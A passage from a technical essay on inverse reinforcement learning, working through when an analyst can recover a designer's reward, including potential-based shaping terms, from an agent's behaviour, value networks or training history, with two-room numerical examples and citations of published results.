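| Advantage of waiting in B, γ = 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage of waiting in B, γ = 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Advantage of waiting in A, γ = 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Advantage of waiting in A, γ = 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| Recovered reward: A go, A wait | 0.45, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Recovered reward: B go, B wait | 0.5, −0.05 | 1, 0 |

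The analyst cannot tell from the behaviour which column applies. Two policies give 2n(k − 1) independent numbers, and the reward has nk. With two actions these are equal, so no equations are left to check the answer. With three or more actions, or with a third agent, the analyst has spare equations and could discover that no common reward fits, for instance because the designer raised the prize for one agent. But these checks cannot detect recomputed shaping, because the task reward is a common reward that fits.

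Observing the agent at a second discount factor is very useful if the analyst has good reason to think the reward numbers stayed fixed. The previous section showed that at γ = 0.9 a prize of 1 with a charge of 0.1 per step produces the same agent as a prize of 1.9 with no charge. The two agents differ at γ = 0.5, where the advantage of waiting in B is −0.55 with the charge and −0.95 with the larger prize.

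### The same discount factor in new surroundings

Changing the environment instead of the discount factor can't expose a shaping term that the code computes from the actual transitions. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds for all transition probabilities, so the term is undetectable in every environment.

This is consistent with Theorem 2, which guarantees a unique reward only among rewards that are a fixed function of state and action. The expected shaping, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), changes whenever the transition probabilities do, so it generally isn't a fixed function of state and action. If the task reward is such a function, it is the only reward that the analyst can find.

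For example, a second building could have the same two rooms with a conveyor belt running through them. The belt carries an agent that waits in A to B, and one that waits in B to the exit. The designer gives a reward of 1 for choosing "go" in B, adds shaping with Φ(B) = 0.5, and keeps γ = 0.9. Both actions now lead to the same place, so the difference between waiting and going is w − g. The shaping adds 0.45 to both actions in A and −0.5 to both actions in B, so it cancels. The analyst sees a difference of 0 in A and −1 in B. Together with the advantages from the first building, this gives a reward of 1 for going in B and 0 for everything else, which is the task reward.

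If the designer had copied the four shaped numbers from the first building instead of recomputing them, the differences would be −0.45 and −0.55, and the analyst would recover the shaped reward.

A small change to the task causes a worse problem. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit by any means. In the building with the conveyor belt, waiting in B is now as good as going, so w_B − g_B = 0. In the first building, w_B − 0.1g_B = −0.1 as before. Solving these equations gives g_B = w_B = −1/9, and room A gives the same value. The analyst concludes that the designer penalises every step by about 0.11 and gives no reward for reaching the exit.

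This is another case of the equivalence between time penalties and prizes. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1/9 per step has the same effect as a prize of 1 for ending the episode, in any environment. The analyst's assumption rules out the true reward, because the true reward for an action depends on where it leads. The time penalty satisfies the assumption and fits both agents' behaviour perfectly.

An analyst could avoid this by letting the reward depend on the next state. Different environments then still help to resolve the ambiguity from S′-redistribution. If a door works 80 per cent of the time, the agent behaves the same whether it gets 1 for getting out, or 2 for getting out and −4 for failing, since both rewards average 0.8 per attempt. If the door works half the time, the averages are 0.5 and −1, and the two rewards lead to different behaviour. But this wider class also contains every potential-shaped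 version of each reward, so no number of environments with the same discount factor could distinguish the prize from the time penalty.

The door example also shows the risk of reusing a reward in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can have any expected value in another, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

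### Choosing the environments

An analyst who controls the experiment can choose the environments instead of relying on whatever pair is available. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that this helps even with perfectly optimal agents, whose behaviour in one environment reveals little. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. They use no rank condition, because an optimal policy gives inequalities instead of equations. Each experiment rules out the rewards under which some other action would have been better, and the analyst keeps the rewards that no experiment has ruled out.

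If the analyst can set the transition probabilities freely, the number of experiments they need grows only logarithmically. For example, suppose the analyst already knows the agent's best and worst states and assigns them rewards of 1 and 0. They offer the agent a choice between staying forever in some third state and a lottery, which puts it in the best state forever with probability p and in the worst state forever otherwise. The agent takes the lottery if p is greater than the third state's reward. By setting p to the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the analyst can find that reward to within a thousandth in ten choices. When only certain environments are available, Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

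They can't recover the reward's scale or an added constant, and they argue that this doesn't matter. They say that two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment differ only in representation, like dollars and cents. That is convincing for someone who wants to predict the agent, but less so for someone asking what the designer wrote. By the same standard, a task reward and its shaped versions would count as the same reward, at least when the code recomputes the shaping for each environment.

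Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many environments the analyst tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state, such as the weather. A designer could give a delivery robot a reward of 5 for every sunny hour without changing its choices, because the robot gets that reward whatever it does.

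This kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless. Rolland and colleagues tested it on a grid of 100 squares where wind pushes the agent in one of four directions. After observing four agents with different wind patterns, they still couldn't identify the reward, and observing more agents didn't narrow it further. But the reward they recovered led to the right policy under a new wind pattern. They also give an exact condition for this, again in terms of ranks. Every reward that fits the observed agents leads to the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing an agent there would not have narrowed the rewards any further.

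Recent work applies these ideas to teaching and games. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that one of two grid layouts with the same kinds of squares leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards. A learner taught only in that less informative layout can fail in the other. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner is a player whose own moves create the different environments in which it observes its opponent.

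### Rewards that depend only on the state

Analysts often observe just one agent in one environment. They can still identify a unique reward function by assuming that the reward for a step depends only on the agent's state, not on its action.

Suppose two rewards of this kind, r(s) and r(s) + δ(s), fit the same noisy agent in a deterministic environment. Since they fit the same policy, they differ by potential shaping, so

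δ(s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every action. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so Φ must be the same in all the states that the agent could reach from s in one step. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them. If a chain of links joins every state to every other, Φ is the same everywhere, and δ is a constant.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) built this assumption into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). They hoped that g would converge to the reward and h would absorb any shaping. Kang shows that even if training succeeds perfectly, the score only matches log π, which the analyst could have found by counting actions. Whether g recovers the reward then depends on whether the score can be split into g and h in only one way. It can if the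 dynamics are deterministic, the reward depends only on the state, and all the states are linked.

Cao and colleagues had already found that the original linking condition left the role of actions unclear. If an agent has only one action and chance decides where it goes next, its behaviour reveals nothing, even if links join all the states. Cao and colleagues prove that the linking condition is exactly right if the environment is deterministic, or if the agent has as many actions with independent effects in every state as there are possible next states. In other random environments, the analyst has to check that no uneven potential has the same expected next value under every action.

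This approach removes shaping when the assumption is true of the task reward. A potential-based shaping term depends on where the agent goes, so the task reward is the only reward of the right form that fits.

If the analyst wrongly assumes that the reward depends only on the current room, the answer may be clean but wrong. The two rooms satisfy the linking condition, since A leads to A or B, and B leads to B or the exit. But the real reward of 1 depends on the action taken in B. Under the analyst's assumption, g = w in each room, and the advantages of −0.1 and −0.09 give a reward of −1/9 in both, so a time penalty again replaces the prize. If the analyst instead attached rewards to the room the agent arrives in, either a prize of 1 for the exit or a penalty of 0.1 for every arrival in A or B would fit.

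With more actions, the data can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Such a reward has n unknown values, one for each state, and a policy over k actions gives n(k − 1) equations. With two actions there is often some reward that fits, but with five there are four times as many equations as unknowns, so if the assumption is poor, usually no such reward will fit.

Knowing which terms make up the reward can also narrow the set of possible rewards. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of company investment, with 400 states and a productivity level that the company can't influence. Observing two agents gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover all three weights exactly. If the sum also included a shaping term that the code recomputed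 for each agent, this method would not reveal that term's weight.

### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

A deadline changes how an agent behaves as time runs out, so observing the agent at different times before the deadline is somewhat like observing it under different discount factors. With one step left, only the immediate reward matters to the agent, while with two steps left it also considers what it can do next.

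In room B, with one step left, the difference between waiting and going is w_B − g_B. With two steps left, the agent can wait and then go, so the difference is w_B + 0.9g_B − g_B, or w_B − 0.1g_B. For the task reward, these differences are −1 and −0.1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.9g_B = 0.9, so g_B = 1 and w_B = 0. The analyst needs only one agent, but must record its choices separately for each number of steps remaining and assume that the reward doesn't change.

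Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an analyst can identify the reward of an entropy-regularised agent in a deterministic environment. The analyst can always do so if there is some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state and taking any action, and the horizon is at least twice that number. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the analyst can identify the reward at some horizon if and only if no whole number greater than one divides the length of every loop.

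Suppose an agent has to alternate between a day room and a night room, so all its loops have even length. A designer could add 1 to every reward in the day room and subtract 1 from every reward in the night room. Without discounting, this would change the total reward of all paths with the same start and length by the same amount, so the policy would stay the same and would not reveal the change. Letting the agent stay put in either room creates a loop of length one and removes this ambiguity. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values in a maze should design the maze so that the mouse can stand still.

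Cao and colleagues extend the result to stochastic environments. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra to express several versions of the question for problems with a time limit, and shows how to include known reward features.

A deadline exposes shaping only if the designer leaves the shaped rewards unchanged on the last step. The differences in B are then −0.55 with one step left and −0.1 with two, and the analyst recovers 0.5 for leaving and −0.05 for waiting. This is the error described in the section on potential shaping, where the potential isn't zero at the time limit. If the designer does set it to zero, the last step's reward differs from the earlier ones. The agent then behaves as if it had only the task reward, so the analyst recovers the task reward.

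Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to change over time and look for the one that fits the policy with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extends each interval for as long as some constant reward fits, and then starts a new one. They prove that this minimises the number of changes. The method could detect a penalty that the designer switched on halfway through each episode. It could not find correct shaping, because the task reward fits with no changes and the shaped reward needs at least one.

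### One reward that the analyst already knows

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity with an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward they already know. Kang explains how this works. If the anchor's reward is zero, the formula for the entropy-regularised policy gives

v(s) = γE[v(s′)] − λ log π(a₀ | s)

where a₀ is the anchor and the expectation is over the states it leads to. The right side contains nothing unknown except v. The equation has a unique solution, for the same reason that the equation for the value function does, and v then gives every other reward. The anchor doesn't restrict what the other rewards may be.

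In the two rooms, suppose the analyst anchors the reward for waiting at zero. For the Boltzmann-rational agent, this gives −0.1g_B = −0.1, so leaving B is worth 1 and going from A to B is worth 0. This is the task reward, even if the agent was trained with Φ(B) = 0.5. If the analyst instead learned from a leaked line of code that waiting earns −0.05 in B and 0 in A, the same calculation would give 0.5 for leaving B and 0.45 for going from A to B. The recovered reward therefore includes the shaping if the anchor's value comes from the total reward, but not if it comes from an idea of what the task should be.

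### Access to the value function

The missing numbers may be stored on a disk, because many training algorithms fit a value network alongside the policy to estimate how much reward the agent can expect from each state. Cao and colleagues note that the policy and the value function together determine the reward completely, because the value function replaces the free v in λ log π(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

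For the Boltzmann-rational agent in the two rooms, with Φ(B) = 0.5, an accurate network for the optimal values would give 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Using the advantages in place of λ log π, the analyst calculates rewards of 0.5 for leaving B, −0.1 − 0.45 + 0.5 = −0.05 for waiting there, and −0.45 + 0.9 = 0.45 for going from A to B. This gives the total reward whether or not the designer coded the shaping correctly, which a second environment does not. The only remaining ambiguity is S′-redistribution, so the analyst learns the expected reward for each action but not how the reward varies with the outcome.

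A network that estimates the Q-function is better still. Skalse and colleagues prove that the Q-function of any policy fixes the expected reward, because

r(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − γE[Q_π(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's next action. This needs no behavioural model and no value for β, and it works even for an agent that never makes mistakes. If an agent always takes the door because of a fine for breaking the window, its policy gives only a lower limit on the fine. An accurate Q-function gives the exact amount.

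Real value networks only give estimates. If the values of A and B could each be wrong by 0.05, the reward for going from A to B could be wrong by 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, which is larger than some of the terms in this example. Estimates are likely to be worse for actions that the agent rarely tried, including the heavily penalised ones that the analyst most wants to know about. The analyst also has to check whether the network's values include the randomness bonus, because the formula for the reward depends on it.

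## What the training process shows that the finished policy does not

Besides value networks, training often leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent from different stages, and a learning curve, which records how its score changed. Some agents are also unfinished because the designer stopped training early. The proof that potential shaping is invisible applies only to a fully trained agent, so an analyst might hope to detect the shaping while the agent is still learning.

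The training process can provide evidence of a shaping term, but that evidence is ambiguous because a different set of starting values would affect learning in exactly the same way.

### Shaping as a head start

Q-learning is a standard training algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the algorithm updates one entry:

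Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ, where δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The error δ is the gap between the old estimate and the estimate implied by the latest step. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

A shaped Q-learner starts with a table Q₀ and receives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. A head-start Q-learner receives only r, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, they make the same updates.

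The proof is by induction. Suppose that every entry in the head-start learner's table, Q′, is so far exactly Φ(s) higher than the shaped learner's, as it is at the start. On the next step, the shaped learner's error is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can move inside the maximum:

δ = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] = r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

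This is the head-start learner's error, so both learners add the same amount to the same entry, and the gap between their tables remains Φ(s).

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions using only the differences between Q-values in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann action selection all meet this condition. Given the same history, both learners then have the same probability of taking each action next, so any given course of training is as likely for one as for the other. Wiewiora's result extends to Sarsa and other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates.

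Suppose that in the two rooms γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 0.5, and that the shaped learner's table starts at zero. In its first episode, the learner goes from A to B, waits once and leaves.

| Step | Error for both learners | Shaped learner's new estimate | Head-start learner's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| B, wait | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.475 |
| B, go | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

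If the agents choose each action with probability proportional to exp(10 × Q), both now wait about 10 per cent of the time in A and 6 per cent in B. After the same episode, an agent with neither shaping nor a head start would wait 50 per cent of the time in A and under 1 per cent in B. With enough training, all three end up waiting 29 per cent of the time in A and 27 per cent in B.

### What an analyst can learn from checkpoints and curves

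A checkpoint from early in training can show that an agent had help, but not whether the help came from shaping or from its starting values. The designer could subtract any function of the state from the shaping potential Φ and add it to the starting values without changing how the agent learns. The analyst can recover at most the sum of Φ and the starting values.

If the analyst knows the starting values, the ambiguity disappears. Suppose they know that the table started at zero, α = 0.5 and β = 10. After the first episode, the log-odds of going rather than waiting in A have risen from 0 to 2.25. Dividing by β gives a change of 0.225 in the estimate, and dividing that by α gives an error of 0.45. With a table of zeros, the error equals the reward, so the total reward for going from A to B, including shaping, was 0.45. The analyst could not have worked this out from the finished policy, however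 much data they had on it.

For this calculation, the analyst must know what the agent experienced between the two checkpoints and run each checkpoint many times to measure its action probabilities. A checkpoint from before training may not reveal the starting values, because its behaviour shows how the values of the actions in a state differ but not their overall level, which is confounded with the shaping.

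Learning curves are much weaker evidence, because an agent can learn slowly even when its reward is shaped. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V\*, which should be the most helpful potential. The agent learned quickly when its initial Q-values were zero, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had still not converged after 100,000 steps. With Φ = V\*, the best actions have a shaped value of zero. An agent that starts at 1 therefore overestimates every action and has to try them all, possibly many times, while an agent that starts at −1 may settle on the first mediocre action it tries.

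A curve of total reward is more useful, because its final level shows what the agent earns from its starting state. If every episode starts in B, the curve for a nearly perfect agent levels off near 1 under the task reward and near 0.5 under the shaped one. That level determines one of the numbers that the policy leaves undetermined, much as a value network would.

### Where the equivalence breaks

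The designer sets the agent's starting values only once, before training. If the potential changes during training, the shaping rewards change too, and no table of starting values can reproduce their effect. Müller and Kudenko note that shaping is then no longer equivalent to choosing starting values, although it still preserves the optimal policy. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), for example, the potential comes from the agent's own current value estimates, so the analyst has no fixed Φ to find. An analyst who found that no starting values could explain an agent's learning would have some reason to suspect that its rewards had changed during training.

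The equivalence also fails if the agent's choices depend on the level of its Q-values, for instance if it explores whenever its highest Q-value is below a threshold. The shaped and head-start learners' Q-values differ in level, so they would explore at different times.

Model-based learners estimate the environment's transitions and rewards, then calculate a good policy from those estimates. If the calculation is exact, shaping cancels out within the estimated model, as it does for a fully trained agent, and these learners have no table of starting values whose effect shaping could reproduce. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) redefined shaping so that these learners could benefit from it.

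### Inferring a reward from an agent that is still learning

Several methods infer a reward from how an agent's policy changes. They need an assumption about how the agent learns, and that assumption determines whether shaping affects the data.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the agent improves its policy in distinct steps. At each step it works out the exact Q-function of its current policy π₁, including the randomness bonus, and then switches to

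π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ_π₁(s, a))

Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so it leaves π₂ and all later policies unchanged. In the two rooms with β = 10, an agent that starts by choosing at random will, after one policy improvement, wait 36 per cent of the time in A and 34 per cent in B, with or without the shaping.

Shaping is visible in a Q-learning agent's behaviour during training because the agent's early value estimates are wrong, and shaping changes how wrong they are. An agent that calculates exact values before each policy improvement makes no such errors, so its training history reveals no more about shaping than its finished policy does.

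Jacq and colleagues prove that two consecutive policies identify the reward up to potential shaping. One reward that fits is

r(s, a) = (1/β)(log π₂(a | s) + γE[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)])

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ in the next state. In room B, this formula gives about −0.04 for leaving and −0.10 for waiting. The designer's task reward was 1 and 0.

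They tested the formula on a small grid, using an agent that had made a single improvement from random behaviour. That agent scored 0.72, while a new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible score. When they also assumed that the reward depended only on the state, they recovered it almost exactly, up to a constant. As the previous section explained, this assumption would remove a designer's shaping rather than reveal it.

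Jacq and colleagues then used recorded behaviour from four simulated robots whose training algorithm didn't match the assumption. On a scale where 0 is the observed robot's first policy and 1 is its last, new agents trained on the recovered rewards scored between 1.40 and 1.54 for three robots and −0.99 for the fourth, the one-legged Hopper. They suspect that Hopper's many early falls made falling look rewarding.

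When applied to recorded behaviour, their software fits one reward to the whole training history and a separate shaping term to each improvement. These terms only absorb the ambiguity in the formula, so an analyst shouldn't mistake them for terms the designer wrote. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends the approach to several agents that learn at the same time.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, instead assume that the agent has a policy with adjustable parameters θ and moves them in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known terms. If ψᵢ is the expected discounted total of term i and wᵢ is its weight, each update is

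θ_new − θ_old = α Σ wᵢ∇ψᵢ

This is a set of linear equations in the weights. It has a unique solution if the gradients ∇ψᵢ, taken over all the observed updates, are linearly independent.

A potential-based shaping term fails this condition because its expected discounted total doesn't depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero. The analyst could give the term any weight without changing the predicted updates.

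In practice, agents estimate the gradient from a limited number of episodes. A common estimator multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the return that followed the action. Shaping lowers that return by Φ(s), which changes each individual update but not the average over the actions in state s. An analyst could therefore in principle detect the shaping from the parameters before and after an update and the exact episodes behind it, but not from the average update alone.

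Ramponi and colleagues tested their method on a grid with five regions, each with its own reward. When they could estimate the gradient accurately, they recovered the reward weights from a single update. The method also worked on agents that used Q-learning or one of two other algorithms that don't follow the gradient. With recorded behaviour from Hopper, it found a reward that worked, while the earlier method failed. None of these tests included a shaping term.

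In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) group an agent's episodes into batches of 15, fit a policy to each, and train a network to find the rewards that explain the changes in policy between batches. The method doesn't require a list of possible reward terms. On a seven-by-seven grid, a new agent trained on the recovered reward did as well as the original. The first 750 of 5,000 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. The results were worse when they fitted the policies with a network twice as wide as the agent's.

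Sivakumar and colleagues' update rule multiplies the gradient by the immediate reward alone, whereas the usual version uses the whole return that follows. Under their rule, shaping terms from successive steps don't cancel. An agent in room A would learn nothing from the task reward, since both actions there earn 0, but would learn to go if shaping added 0.45. The shaping would be visible in the agent's learning, but it could also change the finished policy, because such an agent isn't maximising its return. They didn't test this. Their reward network also takes only the state the agent enters as input, so it could at best approximate a shaping term, which also depends on the state the agent leaves.

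The most recent work makes weaker assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. They prove that an observer of such a learner can infer only which action is best, much as with an optimal agent.

They then consider an agent that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where its estimates Q approach the true optimal values. Counting its actions throughout training gives estimates of those values whose average error tends to zero as training goes on. But the analyst has to fix the sum of the Q-values in each state by convention. Shaping changes exactly that sum, so this method can't recover the shaping. It also averages away the early behaviour, where a Q-learner's shaping would be easiest to see.

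### Whether the designer's knowledge stays in the policy

A potential can contain a complete solution to the task. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) points out that with Φ = V\*, an agent could behave perfectly without considering the future. Yet once training has converged, the policy does not show that the potential contained any of this knowledge.

The knowledge does remain in the policy of an agent that can never look far enough ahead. If an agent plans n steps ahead and ignores everything after that, the shaping terms in its plan add up to γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), and the first part depends on where the plan ends. With n = 1, an agent in room A has no reason under the task reward to prefer going to B over waiting, but it goes if Φ(B) = 0.5. More experience won't change this. In *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lim and colleagues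 use potentials for this kind of agent, which has to rely on approximate planning.

Shaping can also have a lasting effect on behaviour by changing what the agent explores. Suppose a hall has two doors, each leading to a room with an exit that gives a reward of 1. The designer sets Φ = 0.5 in the left-hand room and 0 elsewhere. A Q-learner starts with a table of zeros, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random. The first time it goes left, it receives 0.45 at the door, which raises its estimate for that door above zero, so it always goes left from then on. If it goes right first, it receives nothing at the door and the two estimates stay tied. It therefore settles on the right-hand door only if its first two trips are both to the right. As a result, it settles on the left-hand door in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent without shaping.

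Both routes are optimal, so this is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that shaping preserves the set of optimal policies but doesn't specify which of them the agent will find. One agent going left is weak evidence of shaping, since going left is only 1.5 times as likely with shaping as without. The split among a hundred separately trained agents would be much better evidence, although a head start of 0.5 in the left-hand room would produce the same split.

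If the right-hand exit gives a reward of 2 instead, the agent still settles on the left-hand exit 75 per cent of the time, and that policy is now a bad one. An analyst who assumed it was optimal would conclude that the left-hand exit was worth at least as much as the right. The usual guarantee that Q-learning converges doesn't apply here because it requires the agent to keep trying every action.

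A shaping potential estimated from bad data can do the same kind of damage. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a walking robot for which being stable is worth 5.5 and being unstable 5.0. Estimating these values from recordings of a poor demonstrator, who was responding to something the recordings left out, gives −42 for stable and −23 for unstable. A potential based on these estimates would penalise the robot by 19 for regaining its balance. With enough training and exploration, the robot would still learn to walk properly. If training stopped early, it might well still be avoiding stable positions, though how long the effect would last depends on the algorithm. Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a potential that never underestimates the optimal values gives a better guarantee on how much reward an agent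 loses while learning.

There is experimental evidence that shaping affects the final policies of agents that learn together. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the equivalence between shaping and starting values to this setting. Shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. Even so, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) reports that shaping can improve the agents' final policies. This is probably because there are several equilibria and the potential steers the agents towards a better one.

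Much less is certain about agents that use neural networks. A network adjusts its estimates for many states at once, so a shaped learner has to fit a different function from an unshaped one, and may fit it better or worse. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help an agent with a limited representation of its state, but left the question open. If shaping does help, some of the designer's knowledge could remain in the policy however long training lasts. An analyst would find it hard to distinguish that knowledge from a task reward or the network's errors.

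## When the analyst is wrong about the agent or its environment

To infer a reward from a policy, an analyst needs a behavioural model, a discount factor and the environment's transition probabilities. The exact results so far assume that the analyst has all three right. Some mistakes are harmless, but others can reverse the recovered reward even when they are very small.

Suppose an agent with reward R follows the policy g(R), but the analyst believes that such an agent would follow f(R). The analyst then looks for a reward R̂ that would produce the observed policy if f were correct, so that f(R̂) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R. They also require that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that the inferred reward would be equivalent to R if f were correct. They use two standards of equivalence. The strict one requires R̂ to rank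 all policies as R does, while the lenient one requires only that R̂ and R have the same optimal policies.

### The wrong behavioural model

An analyst who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent can be wrong only about β and still meet the strict standard. Two rewards rank all policies the same way only if their advantages differ by a single positive factor. The log-odds from which the analyst infers the advantages must therefore be a fixed multiple of the agent's true advantages, so the agent is Boltzmann-rational with some other β. Skalse and Abate prove the matching result for entropy-regularised agents. In both cases β can depend on the reward, for example if the agent takes more care when more is at stake.

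The factor does have to be the same in every state. Suppose the agent in the two rooms is sloppier in A (β = 5) than in B (β = 10). An analyst who assumes β = 10 throughout infers the correct advantage for waiting in B, −0.1, but infers −0.045 in A, where the true value is −0.09. For an agent that starts in A, a single wait lowers the true return by the same amount in either room, but the recovered reward favours waiting in A over waiting in B.

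Mixing up the two noisy models causes a similar error. An analyst who mistakes the entropy-regularised agent with β = 10 for a Boltzmann-rational one infers advantages for waiting of −0.052 in A and −0.061 in B, a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.9. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policy. At β = 1 it has the wrong one, because the randomness bonus is so large that the agent waits in B 78 per cent of the time to keep collecting it. The analyst would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to stay.

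The lenient standard allows many more mistakes. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies whenever the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The ε-greedy agent meets this condition. If ε is 0.2, an analyst who assumes β = 10 infers that waiting has an advantage of −0.22 in both rooms. The analyst is right that going is better, but the size of the advantage comes entirely from ε and the assumed β.

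If an analyst assumes perfect optimality, any mistake about the agent makes the inference fail, even by the lenient standard. The analyst expects the agent to divide its choices evenly among the best actions in each state. If a real agent does something else, either no optimal agent would have its policy, and the assumption is plainly false, or its policy belongs to an optimal agent with different best actions, and the analyst infers the wrong ones. For instance, an agent that looks only one step ahead goes half the time and waits half the time in A, so the analyst wrongly concludes that waiting there is as good as going.

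### Small errors in the policy

The analyst may have the right model and still have a slightly wrong policy, because the data are limited or because the agent departs slightly from the model. To study this, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards. They convert each reward to a canonical form, a single representative of all the rewards that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. They then scale both forms to length 1 and take half the distance between them. This distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If it is small, optimising one reward can't lose much of the other, and if it is large, some choice that looks good under one reward loses a lot of the other.

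They prove that when the policy varies continuously with the reward, no limit on the error in the policy, however tight, guarantees a distance below 1. The problem arises with rewards that barely affect the agent. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 waits at B 49.98 per cent of the time if leaving earns 0.001, and 50.25 per cent of the time if leaving earns −0.001. An error of 0.3 percentage points could therefore lead the analyst to infer the exact opposite of the true reward.

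Assuming that the reward isn't tiny is not enough, because shaping can make a tiny reward large. Adding a potential of 100 in room B makes the numbers in both rewards large without changing either policy. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises among rewards of any fixed size. To rule it out, the analyst would need to assume a minimum size for the part of the reward that remains after the shaping is removed.

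An analyst whose agent clearly prefers some actions should not worry about this theorem. When the true probability of waiting in B is 27 per cent, an error of 0.3 percentage points changes the inferred advantage by only about 0.0015.

### The wrong discount factor

Errors in the discount factor are more serious, because they affect every policy. Suppose the analyst recovers a reward from an agent with discount factor γ₁ and uses it to train or predict another agent with discount factor γ₂. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any policy, there are two rewards that both fit it at γ₁ but come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders at γ₂. This is true for all three behavioural models, however small the difference between γ₁ and γ₂. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect the next state.

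The cause is the remainder that an earlier section used to expose shaping. Potential shaping that is harmless at γ₁ gives an agent with discount factor γ₂ an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) on each step. The policy at γ₁ puts no limit on Φ, so this remainder can be arbitrarily large.

In the two rooms, take γ₁ = 0.9 and suppose the analyst happens to recover the version of the reward with Φ(B) = 20.

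| Room | Action | Recovered reward | Advantage at γ = 0.9 | Advantage at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A | wait | 0 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| B | go | −19 | 0 | −0.82 |
| B | wait | −2 | −0.1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9, this reward fits the observed agent perfectly. At γ = 0.89, the remainder adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to the reward for every step that ends in B. Staying there forever is then worth 0.2/0.11, or about 1.8, compared with 1 for leaving, so the new agent enters B and never leaves. Any potential above 11 in room B has this effect. The potential would have to be above 101 if the new discount factor were 0.899, and above 1,001 if it were 0.8999.

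The analyst can also make the opposite mistake and assume the wrong γ while inferring the reward. Skalse and Abate show that this is no safer, whichever discount factor one later uses to judge the result. They point out that designers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and that the value they used can be hard to work out afterwards.

An analyst with a sensible rule for choosing among the rewards that fit can still infer terms that the designer never wrote if they assume the wrong γ. Suppose the analyst correctly assumes that waiting earns nothing, and observes the usual advantages of −0.09 and −0.1 for waiting. The table shows the results of the same calculation for different assumed values of γ.

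| Assumed γ | Recovered reward for leaving B | Recovered reward for going from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
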